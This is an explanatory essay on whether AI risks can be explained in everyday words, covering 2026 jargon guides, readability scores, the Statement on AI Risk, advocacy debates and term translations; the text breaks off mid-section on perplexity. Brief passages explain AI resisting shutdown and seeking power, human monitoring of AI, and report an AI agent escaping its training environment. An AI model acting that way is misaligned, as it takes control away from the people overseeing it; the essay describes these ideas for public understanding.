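# Explaining AI risks to the public in plain language, and whether technical jargon shuts non-experts out of policy debate

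## What the dispute is about and the words it turns on

People who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to describe them to the public. Many scientists and campaigners want everyday words, because they think technical vocabulary keeps ordinary people out of decisions that affect them. Others reply that technical terms express things everyday words can't, that experts should lead anyway, or that people lose their say when someone else sets the agenda, whatever the wording. People in medicine and law have had similar arguments for decades. The argument about AI stayed mostly among specialists until September 2026, when much of the vocabulary reached newspaper readers within about three weeks.

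On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and accused Anthropic and a previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then posted on X, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Within days, as Franzen recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies and governments to "pace" the frontier, or roughly, to slow development of the most advanced systems.

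News outlets then began running guides to the jargon. Scribner (2026) had published one, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, on the news site Axios by September 9. Zeteo's *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026) promised help with nine terms from a "confusing word salad". A day later Jaipragas (2026), in *A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate*, complained on behalf of "normies" that a "torrent of specialist jargon", including "recursive self-improvement" and "p(doom)", was making the debate harder to follow by the day. VandeHei (2026), in *AI 101*, called the language "just plain weird". Two more guides, Iowa Public Radio's *A plain-English guide to AI jargon* (2026) and CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, came out on October 19.

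None of this proves that jargon shut anyone out. Hubinger's post has no jargon. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, could only guess why the post caught on when similar warnings had not, and wondered whether the timing or the "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" had helped. The jargon came later, when readers asked how such a thing could happen and where the 10% came from.

### Jargon, plain language and the AI risk terms

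Jargon means specialist words that a group uses but outsiders seldom use or understand. Plain language means wording that lets its intended readers find what they need, understand it and use it the first time they read it, which is close to the International Plain Language Federation's definition. Both depend on the reader, so a sentence about "model weights" is plain to an engineer but jargon to most people outside the field.

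Readers who meet "p(doom)" for the first time can tell that they don't know the term. They may not notice that they have misunderstood "alignment", "agent" or "frontier", because these are ordinary words used in a special sense. VandeHei wrote the guide as a conversation with an imaginary reader, who gets lost at "frontier lab" and learns that it is just a label for the top AI companies. Simon Fraser University's *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026) reports researchers' charge that the industry picks words such as "hallucination" to blur who is responsible.

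A reader needs only a handful of terms to follow the argument.

- AI risk covers every possible harm from AI, from present ones such as fraud or job loss to human extinction, so a speaker has to state which harm they mean.
- Existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.
- P(doom) is one person's guess at the probability that AI causes that kind of catastrophe.
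- Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match or exceed human abilities across many different areas.
- Superintelligence is AI that, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) put it in *The Problem*, "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities".
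- Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves itself and builds its successor, which then does the same.

People use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. Zeteo warned readers that AGI has no single definition. In the same entry, it reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman expects to reach AGI by the end of the year, while Amodei dismisses the term as a "marketing term". Without an agreed definition, it is hard to see how anyone could check Altman's forecast.

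P(doom) has a similar problem. Scribner told readers that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A week later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defined p(doom) only as the probability of human extinction. Shendruk also restated Hubinger's figure as the chance that AI destroys us "by 2030", although a decade from September 2026 runs to 2036. That error doesn't affect Shendruk's main complaint, that the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The numerical estimates Scribner collected range from 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range of 10% to 25%, to 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of that gap may come from people estimating different things. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who offers 10% to 20%, says anyone giving such a number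 is making a wild guess.

Loose usage matters most for recursive self-improvement (RSI), because people are proposing policy around it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Companies now use the term in at least two ways, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press explainer. Some apply it whenever AI gives any feedback that improves a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job with no human involved. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the reporters that a kind of RSI has gone on for years, referring to engineers who use one model to help write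 the next. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called RSI probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity", but he meant a chain of systems that design their successors alone. Longer phrases such as "AI that helps people build the next AI" and "AI that builds the next AI by itself" would have kept the two meanings separate.

### Three claims that people run together

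Campaigners for clearer language tend to make three claims together: that everyday words can convey the dangers of AI, that jargon keeps people out of the debate, and that the public should share in the decisions. Cairo Review's *AI Governance Glossary* opens this way, describing the clarification of technical terms as "essential for meaningful democratic oversight". Its later entry on "deployment conditions" mentions rules "mandating continuous telemetry". Citizens who look up "telemetry" will usefully learn that it means a system sending back data about its own operation, but knowing this doesn't give them a part in writing the rule.

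A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Someone might think that "AI could kill everyone" is all a voter needs to hear, but doubt that jargon ever kept voters out of the debate. A supporter of technocracy, which is rule by technical experts, can agree that jargon excludes people and approve of that. A supporter of citizens' panels, in which ordinary people hear evidence and make recommendations, may think the technical terms are necessary and want a few days to teach them.

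Each claim also needs different evidence. To find out whether everyday words can convey the danger, researchers have to ask readers what they understood. Whether jargon puts people off is a causal question that experiments have tested. The claim that the public ought to share in decisions about AI needs an argument about democracy. Experiments can't establish it, although facts about how well citizens decide are relevant.

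### The Statement on AI Risk

The best-known attempt to state the worst danger briefly is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on May 30, 2023, three years before the September guides. Its single sentence of 22 words reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, credited the idea to David Krueger, then an AI professor at Cambridge, in a post that WRAL TechWire quoted. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the organizers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then circulated at the big AI companies, where some employees signed. By publication day it had more than 350 signatures, including those of the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two months earlier, the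 Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in building the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few worked at the leading companies.

The Center deliberately kept the statement short. Hendrycks told Roose that the Center wanted to unite experts who agreed that the danger was serious but disagreed about its nature or the remedy, and that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. On the statement's page, the Center said it wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously, so that each worried researcher would know about the others and know that everyone else knew. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private.

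So the sentence served a purpose among experts before it served one among the public, and the drafters accepted vagueness in exchange for wide agreement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out on publication that it did not specify the risks. The headline on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size, whereas the sentence itself ranks priorities. People have read the sentence in conflicting ways ever since.

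### How hard is the statement to read?

One way to put a number on difficulty is the reading-ease formula that Rudolf Flesch worked out in the early 1940s:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier reading. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch explains why the score depends on sentence length and word length. Readers have to keep a sentence's ideas in mind until the full stop, so a longer sentence gives them more to hold. Long words tend to have prefixes and suffixes, which take effort to understand, and counting syllables is a quick substitute for counting those. "John loves Mary" scores 92, while "John has a profound affection for Mary" scores 67.

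The Statement on AI Risk scores about 19 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier reading. Flesch set the minimum for Plain English at 60 and classed anything under 30 as very difficult, at the level of college graduates. The statement falls between the *Harvard Law Review*, at 32, and a standard car insurance policy, at 10. It is one sentence of 22 words and 43 syllables. The formula starts at 206.835 and subtracts about 22.3 points for the sentence's length and 165.4 for its average of 1.95 syllables per word. The low score comes almost entirely from long words like "mitigating", "priority" and "societal-scale". A sentence of the same length with an average of 1.5 syllables per word would score about 58.

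The result depends slightly on how many syllables "AI" is given. Flesch counts every abbreviation as one syllable, which raises the statement's score to 23. Hubinger's post, which describes much the same danger, scores about 70 by that rule. The syllable count matters much more in a very short sentence. "AI could kill everyone" scores 76 if "AI" has one syllable and 55 if it has two, so it passes as Plain English only on the first count.

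That comparison is good evidence that shorter words were available, but weak evidence about what readers understood. The score would be the same if the statement's 22 words were in random order. ">10%" counts as one one-syllable word, though it was the part of Hubinger's post that needed the most explaining. Replacing "recursive self-improvement" with "RSI" improves the score but makes the text harder to understand. KP Washington Research's *How to measure readability?* notes that some short words are not well understood, and that the formulas don't account for how a writer has organized and laid out the text. Wikipedia's *Flesch–Kincaid readability tests* notes that they also don't account for differences between readers, which matters because plain language by definition depends on the reader. Flesch was confident that any complex, legalistic word has a Plain English translation, but the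 formula does not measure whether the translation means the same thing.

### From deficit to dialogue

Someone who rewrites the statement until it scores 80 will expect different results depending on why they think the public doesn't already support them. The explanation accepted in British science policy for this lack of support changed between 1985 and 2000.

In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *The Public Understanding of Science*, a report by a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. It argued that scientists had a duty to communicate with the public, and that people who understood more science would make better decisions, at home and as citizens. Critics later used the term "deficit model" for an assumption they saw behind such efforts, that the public disagrees with scientists mainly because it lacks information. The sociologist Brian Wynne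 had studied a case that did not fit this assumption well. After fallout from the Chernobyl reactor reached the hills of Cumbria in 1986, government scientists told sheep farmers that restrictions on their flocks would last about three weeks. The scientists had relied on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay soils, but on the peaty uplands it stayed in the grass for years. The farmers had good reason to distrust the experts, and knew things about hill grazing that the experts had not asked about.

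Mad cow disease damaged public trust more widely. Ministers had assured the public that British beef was safe, but in 1996 the government announced a probable link between the cattle disease and a fatal human one. A fight over genetically modified crops followed. In 2000 *Science and Society*, a report by a House of Lords committee, described a crisis of trust and concluded that supplying more information would not end it. The committee wanted dialogue, in which scientists and officials explain themselves but also listen to the public's values and worries, early enough for the answers to matter.

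Both approaches use plain language. Under the deficit model, experts use it to convey the facts and expect agreement to follow. In a dialogue, it lets people respond, and they may fully understand a warning but still reject the policy that comes with it.

The Royal Society itself had changed its position by the time it wrote about AI. Its 2020 note *Communicating AI*, which summarizes a workshop with researchers and journalists, advises avoiding jargon, respecting the audience's own expertise, and designing systems together with the communities they affect. The note also cites a 2016 survey in which only 9% of people had heard of "machine learning", the technique behind most modern AI. Drawing on earlier arguments over climate change, nuclear power and genetic modification, it adds that stories of extreme fear can do some good, for instance by getting people to consider safety early.

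## The case for describing AI dangers in everyday words

People who favor everyday words usually begin by claiming that the main worry about AI is simple. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide for anyone raising the subject with newcomers, advises readers to "skip the jargon" and use two sentences instead: many experts expect AIs far more intelligent and powerful than humans to arrive soon, and the worry is that people may well be unable to control them. The Center's exact wording scores about 73 for reading ease if "AIs" counts as one syllable, compared with 23 for its Statement on AI Risk.

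The Center argues that specialist terms might alienate newcomers, and that the point of speaking is to get a problem across, "not show off". It suggests replacing "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes", and "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control". These aren't exact matches, since extinction is only one kind of existential risk. But an approximate phrase gives newcomers some idea of the problem, which an unknown term doesn't.

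The Center attributes only the first of the two sentences to experts, though a listener could easily take both as expert opinion. Neither sentence explains why an AI that people can't control would hurt anyone. García Martínez, who works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, briefed over 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) warns that saying only "AI poses an extinction risk" invites the reply "How so?", which a campaigner lacks the standing to answer convincingly. García Martínez found it worked better to read out the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, hand over the list of signatories, and then explain what might be worrying them.

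The explanation also has to be plain. One of García Martínez's lines is that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI develops its abilities from large amounts of data, and looking inside it reveals little about how it works. Lawmakers need to be able to repeat such lines when constituents ask why they signed something, which is a good reason to use plain language even with lawmakers who would have understood the technical version.

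By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's campaign statement, García Martínez reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, although staffers and members of Parliament had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". About one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support it. It's harder to say that the word helped, because ControlAI didn't test a softer statement, and García Martínez also gives some credit to visible harms such as deepfakes and to the speed of AI development. The wording is also fairly mild, since a cautious politician can agree that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a priority without predicting anything.

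### Simple words and frank content

Speakers can use everyday words and still avoid the subject. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, describes urging the other guests at a dinner to speak their minds about AI to an elected official. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that the real worry was "recursive self-improvement and superintelligence wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

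The guest's remark was easy to understand but evasive for someone whose main fear was extinction. The official's was frank but full of jargon. Hubinger's post in September 2026 was both simple and frank. Soares gives an example of a remark that is neither, in which a speaker who believes the danger is substantial talks about companies "managing those tail risks". He objects even to the word "risks", arguing that passengers in a car heading for a cliff should shout "stop" rather than propose a discussion of gravity risks.

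Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what you think the real problem is. A speaker can do that politely, for example by telling a senator that they don't have to agree. This advice is mostly about what to say, so it differs from the advice to skip jargon, which is about word choice.

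In practice, the Center for AI Safety's advice conflicts with Soares's. The Center tells speakers to avoid hyperbole, leave people some hope, and begin with shared values or with incidents that have already happened, such as deepfake frauds. Worries about unemployment can also be an opening, because they are often worries about losing control over one's life. Soares would accept some of this from a person who cares mainly about fraud or jobs, but thinks it is a mistake from someone who expects extinction.

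Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their book, give four reasons.

- Listeners notice dishonesty. If speakers argue from a problem they privately consider secondary, the argument won't quite make sense, and they will look confused or sly.
- The caution is probably unnecessary, because in the pair's experience officials respond better to direct talk about superintelligence than to talk about deepfakes.
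- Solving the other problems leaves this one in place. A law against deepfakes doesn't stop a company from building superintelligence.
- There may be no time to lead people from familiar issues up to the unfamiliar one over many years.

The argument about honesty would hold even if frankness lost votes, but the claim about how officials respond is factual, and Soares offers several kinds of evidence for it.

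### How good is the evidence for frankness?

The best evidence comes from Soares and Yudkowsky's search for advance praise for their book. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Almost everyone they reached through a distant personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, thought the issue was important, and most endorsed the book. Soares also reports that few of the famous people they cold-emailed answered, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

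This is a surprising amount of support for a book with that title, but people can endorse a book without agreeing with it. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. The endorsers also had a whole book in which to follow the argument, rather than one blunt sentence. When Soares wrote, no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public, although Congressman Brad Sherman later held it up at a hearing and recommended it.

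Soares's other main case is SB 1047, a California bill that Soares says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had already been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid, since politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance went on treating AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. Soares asks why people who really thought everyone was going to die would propose annual reports.

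Soares concedes that each side could fit the veto of SB 1047 to what it already believed, so the bill can't show that frankness wins votes. In the replies, a commenter posting as Buck asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. Soares answered that the aim was a different bill, built around the risk of extinction. Soares recalled that the original advice came with a warning that such a bill was less likely to pass, though it would do more for the public conversation.

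A commenter from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, described trying to recruit people over other worries, expecting them to become concerned about extinction later, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. The organizers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. The commenter wasn't sure why, and now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does. But this was one failed attempt, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a British experiment in which extinction motivated people least.

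A bigger test than any of these came in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an "esoteric debate" turning into a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and the public within a week. Senator Bernie Sanders was soon telling people that AI's own builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity", the kind of repeatable line that García Martínez recommends. Sanders was already concerned about AI, though, and Common Dreams called him one of the few members of Congress to have sounded the alarm consistently.

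### Objections in the replies

In the original version of his post, Soares advised people to share their concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". Buck agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but objected to treating a claim as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they lose the chance to say that the claim isn't obvious to them and ask why anyone believes it. Buck tends to signal that some claims, such as "AI is a huge deal", are easier to accept than others, such as "the AI might want to take our stuff".

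Soares accepted most of this, denied wanting anyone to fake certainty, and reworded the sentence to ask speakers to remember "how straightforward and sensible and widely supported the key elements are". Soares was thinking of people whose estimates of the chance of disaster range from 25% to 90%, and who get so absorbed in that disagreement that an official asking for their view hears only hesitation. Soares thought they would do better to start with what they are sure of, which is that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. Buck doubted that many people hesitate for this reason.

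Commenters also objected to "widely supported". Soares had written that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance of danger is really small, but commenters named Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky's arguments who had put the chance at around 1%. One had met other educated skeptics whose estimates were no higher. Soares replied, correctly, that "most anyone" allows for exceptions. But a senator who is told that the experts agree and then meets an exception may feel misled, so the Center for AI Safety's phrase, "many experts", is safer.

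One commenter, who puts the danger nearer 25%, raised a harder problem. At that level of risk, they wrote, a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse, so it would be dishonest to announce that the whole thing is ridiculous and should stop. They compared this to Iranian leftists saying the Shah's regime should stop, who had a point but did not want what followed. Another commenter answered that people with such mixed views often end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive, when they would stop if they could. The first agreed that this is an easy mistake and now tries to say "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this" before the rest. Someone with a complicated opinion needs more than one sentence to report it honestly, so being frank here means giving up some simplicity.

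### The atomic scientists' campaign

The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a similar choice in 1945. On October 3, two months after Hiroshima, President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill on the control of atomic energy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the scientists objected that military officers could end up running the new commission and that a researcher who shared atomic information could face five years in prison. Representative May allowed a single day of hearings, with testimony from witnesses close to the War Department.

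Leo Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists lobbied in Washington. They founded what became the Federation of American Scientists to push for a law ensuring civilian control of atomic energy and to educate the public about it. Farmers, veterans, trade unionists, women's clubs and the League of Women Voters backed them. Representative Andrew May added a second day of hearings on the May-Johnson bill. Truman dropped that bill before the end of November, as the American Physical Society recounts, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill on December 20. On August 1, 1946, Truman signed an amended version of McMahon's bill that put a civilian commission in charge.

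Albert Einstein wrote in *The real problem is in the hearts of men*, a widely read 1946 article, "To the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy." He admitted that not even scientists fully understood atomic energy, but thought that anyone who heard a few facts could see that the danger was real and too important to leave to "generals, Senators, and diplomats". People who want AI risks described in plain language rely on the same distinction between knowing how a technology works and knowing that it might kill people.

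The dates weaken this precedent. Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in May 1946, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Nuclear Age II*, about six months after Truman had abandoned the May-Johnson bill. The committee opened its million-dollar appeal to teach the public six facts about atomic energy that November, as Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) reported, three months after the Act became law. So the public campaign can't have contributed much to the Act. The scientists won mainly by lobbying, with the backing of organized groups, and the question they won on, whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, required no physics. The senators did need some physics, and spent much of November and December 1945 learning it from scientists.

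The scientists had hoped for open research, but the Act kept almost all information about weapons and nuclear materials secret unless the commission released it. Their larger aim was international control, for which Einstein most wanted public support, but that failed as the Cold War set in.

A technical subject can contain a political question that anyone can answer, which is encouraging for AI. Whether a company should be allowed to build a machine it may not be able to control is arguably such a question. But nobody in 1945 had to explain that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Scientists agreed that the weapon worked, even though they disagreed about the bill (Robert Oppenheimer at first saw no pressing problem with it). With superintelligence, the experts disagree about the danger itself. Some of the loudest warnings also come from people who sell AI, and García Martínez found that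 parliamentarians sometimes dismiss those warnings as hype to attract investors.

### Learning to talk like a defense intellectual

In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Carol Cohn (1987) describes learning the specialized language of nuclear strategists. She was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons in 1984, and then spent a year among the strategists at a university center. They called dead civilians "collateral damage" and an attack on cities a "countervalue" attack. They pronounced the acronym for submarine-launched cruise missiles "slick'ems", and Cohn admits that the strategists' words were fun to say.

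Cohn believed that expert language serves to exclude outsiders, and tested this by asking well-informed questions in ordinary English. The men responded as though Cohn were "ignorant, simpleminded, or both". Cohn soon gave up on ordinary English and began using terms like "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements", which led to long and detailed conversations.

In the new vocabulary, the nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which meant a balance of weapons. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. Using it, Cohn could discuss nuclear weapons for days without once thinking of the people they would burn. Outsiders therefore had to choose between plain English, which nobody took seriously, and a language in which their objections were almost impossible to state.

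This is one observer's account of one center. Cohn was also a woman and a newcomer in what the article calls an almost entirely male world, so the men might have dismissed her whatever words she used. Still, no other source here describes so closely what happens to a person who learns the jargon to be heard.

Parts of Cohn's account are easy to recognize in AI. "P(doom)" is as jaunty as "slick'em". *AI 2027* is a scenario that ends with AI killing nearly everyone, and one of Soares's commenters complained that its authors elsewhere refer to this as AI that "could move against humans". The parallel is weaker on the main point, because "existential risk" is a term about people dying, and insiders such as Hubinger say so in public. British parliamentarians also received plain speech much better than Cohn's strategists had, perhaps because parliamentarians are generalists who have to explain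 themselves to voters. Their reaction is little evidence of how AI engineers would respond to plain speech in a meeting.

Cohn also doubted that better words would be enough. According to one analysis of the time, a country that struck first would end up worse off than its victim, because it had to use two missiles to destroy one. The victim would have suffered perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions, but the analysis counted only missiles. Saying "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" wouldn't have changed what it counted. Cohn also came to suspect that strategic language mostly justified decisions that officials had made for other reasons. If AI companies build bigger models because their rivals do, the public won't learn much about that motive from safety policies rewritten in plain English.

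## The case for keeping technical terms

The technical vocabulary of Cohn's strategists left out the dead. People who defend technical terms in AI policy reply that ordinary words leave things out too. Their best examples are verbs, as when headlines report that an AI "lied" or "schemed". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) finds similar wording in legislation, where tools "make" consequential decisions.

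### Verbs in laws and contracts

Brookings gives an example from public procurement. If a specification asks for a system that can "see an apple", the supplier has little guidance on what to build and the buyer has no clear standard to test against. Brookings would have the buyer define the image conditions, the performance threshold and the error tolerance. For example, using invented numbers, the buyer might ask for a system that finds at least 98% of the apples in daylight photographs and labels no more than 1% of other fruit as apples. If the system then misses half the apples at dusk, the contract shows that the supplier never promised it would work at dusk. With "see an apple", the two sides would have to argue about it, because a person who can see apples can usually see them at dusk.

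Human-like verbs also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a failure. "AI makes a decision" describes two events as one: a system produces an output, and somebody chooses to act on it. People also choose the training data, the objective and the passing score. Brookings therefore recommends that statutes use verbs such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank", and keep "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. Instead of saying "AI verifies identity", a statute would name the contractor that runs a face-matching algorithm, the developer that trained it, the data and the thresholds, so that someone the system wrongly rejects knows where to complain.

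This is a strong case for exact wording but a weaker one for jargon. "Score" and "rank" are everyday words, and the rewritten sentence is longer but not much harder to read. Some of the misleading words are themselves technical terms. In early AI research, an "agent" was a system that selects actions to optimize a performance measure, and "memory" was stored data. These terms became misleading when marketers and policymakers used them as if they described a person.

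Brookings also counts it as a public misconception that AI systems are beyond human control. Someone who fears extinction expects future systems to become exactly that. A vocabulary in which only people and institutions ever act suits a law on face matching, but a law on superintelligence needs some way to describe what a system does when nobody told it to. (Whether human-like verbs mislead ordinary readers is a separate question, which experimenters have tested.)

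### Is everyday language fit for making rules?

*A Frame for Communication Control*, by the legal scholars Schmidt and Zhang (2025), argues that everyday language has proven "unsuitable for the job" of debating who may communicate what online, now that AI systems produce so much of the text. Schmidt and Zhang think good rules emerge from debate among the people who have to live with them, and that such a debate needs a shared language. Everyday language is shared, and people already use it to discuss AI on talk shows, in newsrooms and in parliaments. In their view, though, it falls short because arguments over climate, migration and pandemics keep ending in taboos, impasses and shouting matches. They want something closer to the language that diplomats developed over long practice.

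Chinese and American officials could sincerely agree that they want "safe" messaging while wanting opposite things. The messaging app WeChat, for example, complies with China's rules on tracing who sent a message, and by doing so violates the American privacy rules that WhatsApp claims to follow.

Schmidt and Zhang's remedy is less convincing. They propose scoring each party to a debate from 1 to 3 on how strongly order, profit, human dignity and factual truth attract it. A party at [2,3,1,1] cares moderately about order, strongly about profit and little about the rest. The scores are less exact than they look, since the society around Confucius gets a 3 for human dignity in one passage and a 1 in another. Schmidt and Zhang admit that the method may seem "informal and imprecise", and say this doesn't bother them.

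It's also doubtful that everyday language caused those shouting matches. People who disagree about migration mostly want different things, and a new vocabulary wouldn't change that. Schmidt and Zhang themselves concede that professional languages produce tunnel vision, that any new jargon will tend to become another professional language, and that two scholars can't create one alone, since it has to grow out of use. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that people who write a rule together need words with agreed meanings, which everyday words seldom have.

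### "Risk" and "harm"

Experts use even plain words like "risk" and "harm" inconsistently. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, call the difference simple: a harm has already happened and a risk lies in the future. Their examples of experts ignoring this difference include a Microsoft taxonomy that classes "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something goes wrong. A 2023 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch lists security breaches as harms alongside lost money, and a Google DeepMind paper uses the two words interchangeably. Pownall and Kanayama are slightly imprecise too, defining risks as impacts that "will occur", when most people would say "might".

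Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, make roughly the same distinction between present and future. Yet their "clear example of AI risk in action" is an Amazon recruiting tool that favored male candidates, which was a harm by Pownall and Kanayama's definition.

The choice between "risk" and "harm" has consequences for law. The European Union's AI Act sets safety requirements according to a system's level of risk, whereas Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in 2025, classified systems by their harmful impact. Coleman and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on risk because advanced AI is unpredictable and preventing harm is better than reacting to it. Pownall and Kanayama suspect that companies like the word "risk" because it shifts attention from damage they have already done to damage that may never happen. Soares has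 nearly the opposite objection, that the word makes a probable catastrophe sound like something for a risk manager to handle.

A minister who promises to "reduce the risks of AI" can please people with different concerns without promising anything specific. Keller (2024) makes a similar complaint in *Beyond the Buzz* about "intelligence" and "emergent capabilities", which politicians and broadcasters use daily in senses that researchers may not share.

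### Three translations

Translating a few terms shows what a plain version costs, and sometimes what it gains.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would help achieve a very wide range of final goals, and that many capable goal-seeking systems are therefore likely to pursue them. A plain version is "Whatever job you give a very capable AI, it may want more power and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any job." Stuart Russell's shorter version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

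Both versions keep the logic but lose the condition that the thesis covers only systems that pursue goals and can work out what would get in the way. The word "want" also suggests ambition, when the point of the thesis is that no ambition is necessary. But the plain version invites a good question that the technical phrase tends to discourage: if a chess program has a goal, why doesn't it resist being switched off? It doesn't resist because it plans moves on a board and has no model of the switch. A listener who asks this has found the premise behind much of the expert disagreement, which is whether future AI will make plans about the world, including its own off switch.

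Alignment means making a system pursue what its makers or users intend. The Center for AI Safety's suggested plain-language version, "keeping AIs under human control", describes a different goal. A prisoner is controlled without sharing the guards' goals, and an AI could do what people intend even if nobody could stop it. Some researchers try to give a system the right goals, while others design monitoring and restrictions that should work even if the goals are wrong. A legislator asked to fund "keeping AIs under human control" may therefore fund only monitoring and restrictions, even if the speaker also meant work on the system's goals.

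"Getting AI to do what we want" is closer, but it raises the question of who "we" are. A chatbot that helps a fraudster is aligned with its user, but its maker may object, and the fraudster's victims would. The technical definition has the same ambiguity in the words "makers or users", but a newcomer is more likely to notice it in the plain sentence.

The term "loss of control" already uses everyday words, but AI safety researchers generally use it to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a system and have no clear way to regain that ability. The obvious plain version, "We can't turn it off", leaves out cases in which people could turn a system off but won't, because hospitals and banks have come to depend on it. The everyday sense of "loss of control" is also looser, since it covers a driver who skids for two seconds. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training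 and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped the closed environment in which it was training. "OpenAI lost control of an AI" would be a fair headline in the everyday sense but badly misleading in the researchers' sense, because the company could still stop its work and investigate. Adding "for good" to the plain version would fix most of this.

### Limiting AI by perplexity

The trouble with measures also affects a proposal for limiting AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies set shared limits using a quantity called perplexity.

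A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Researchers then try it on text it hasn't seen, and check what probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. If there are N pieces and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_N,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

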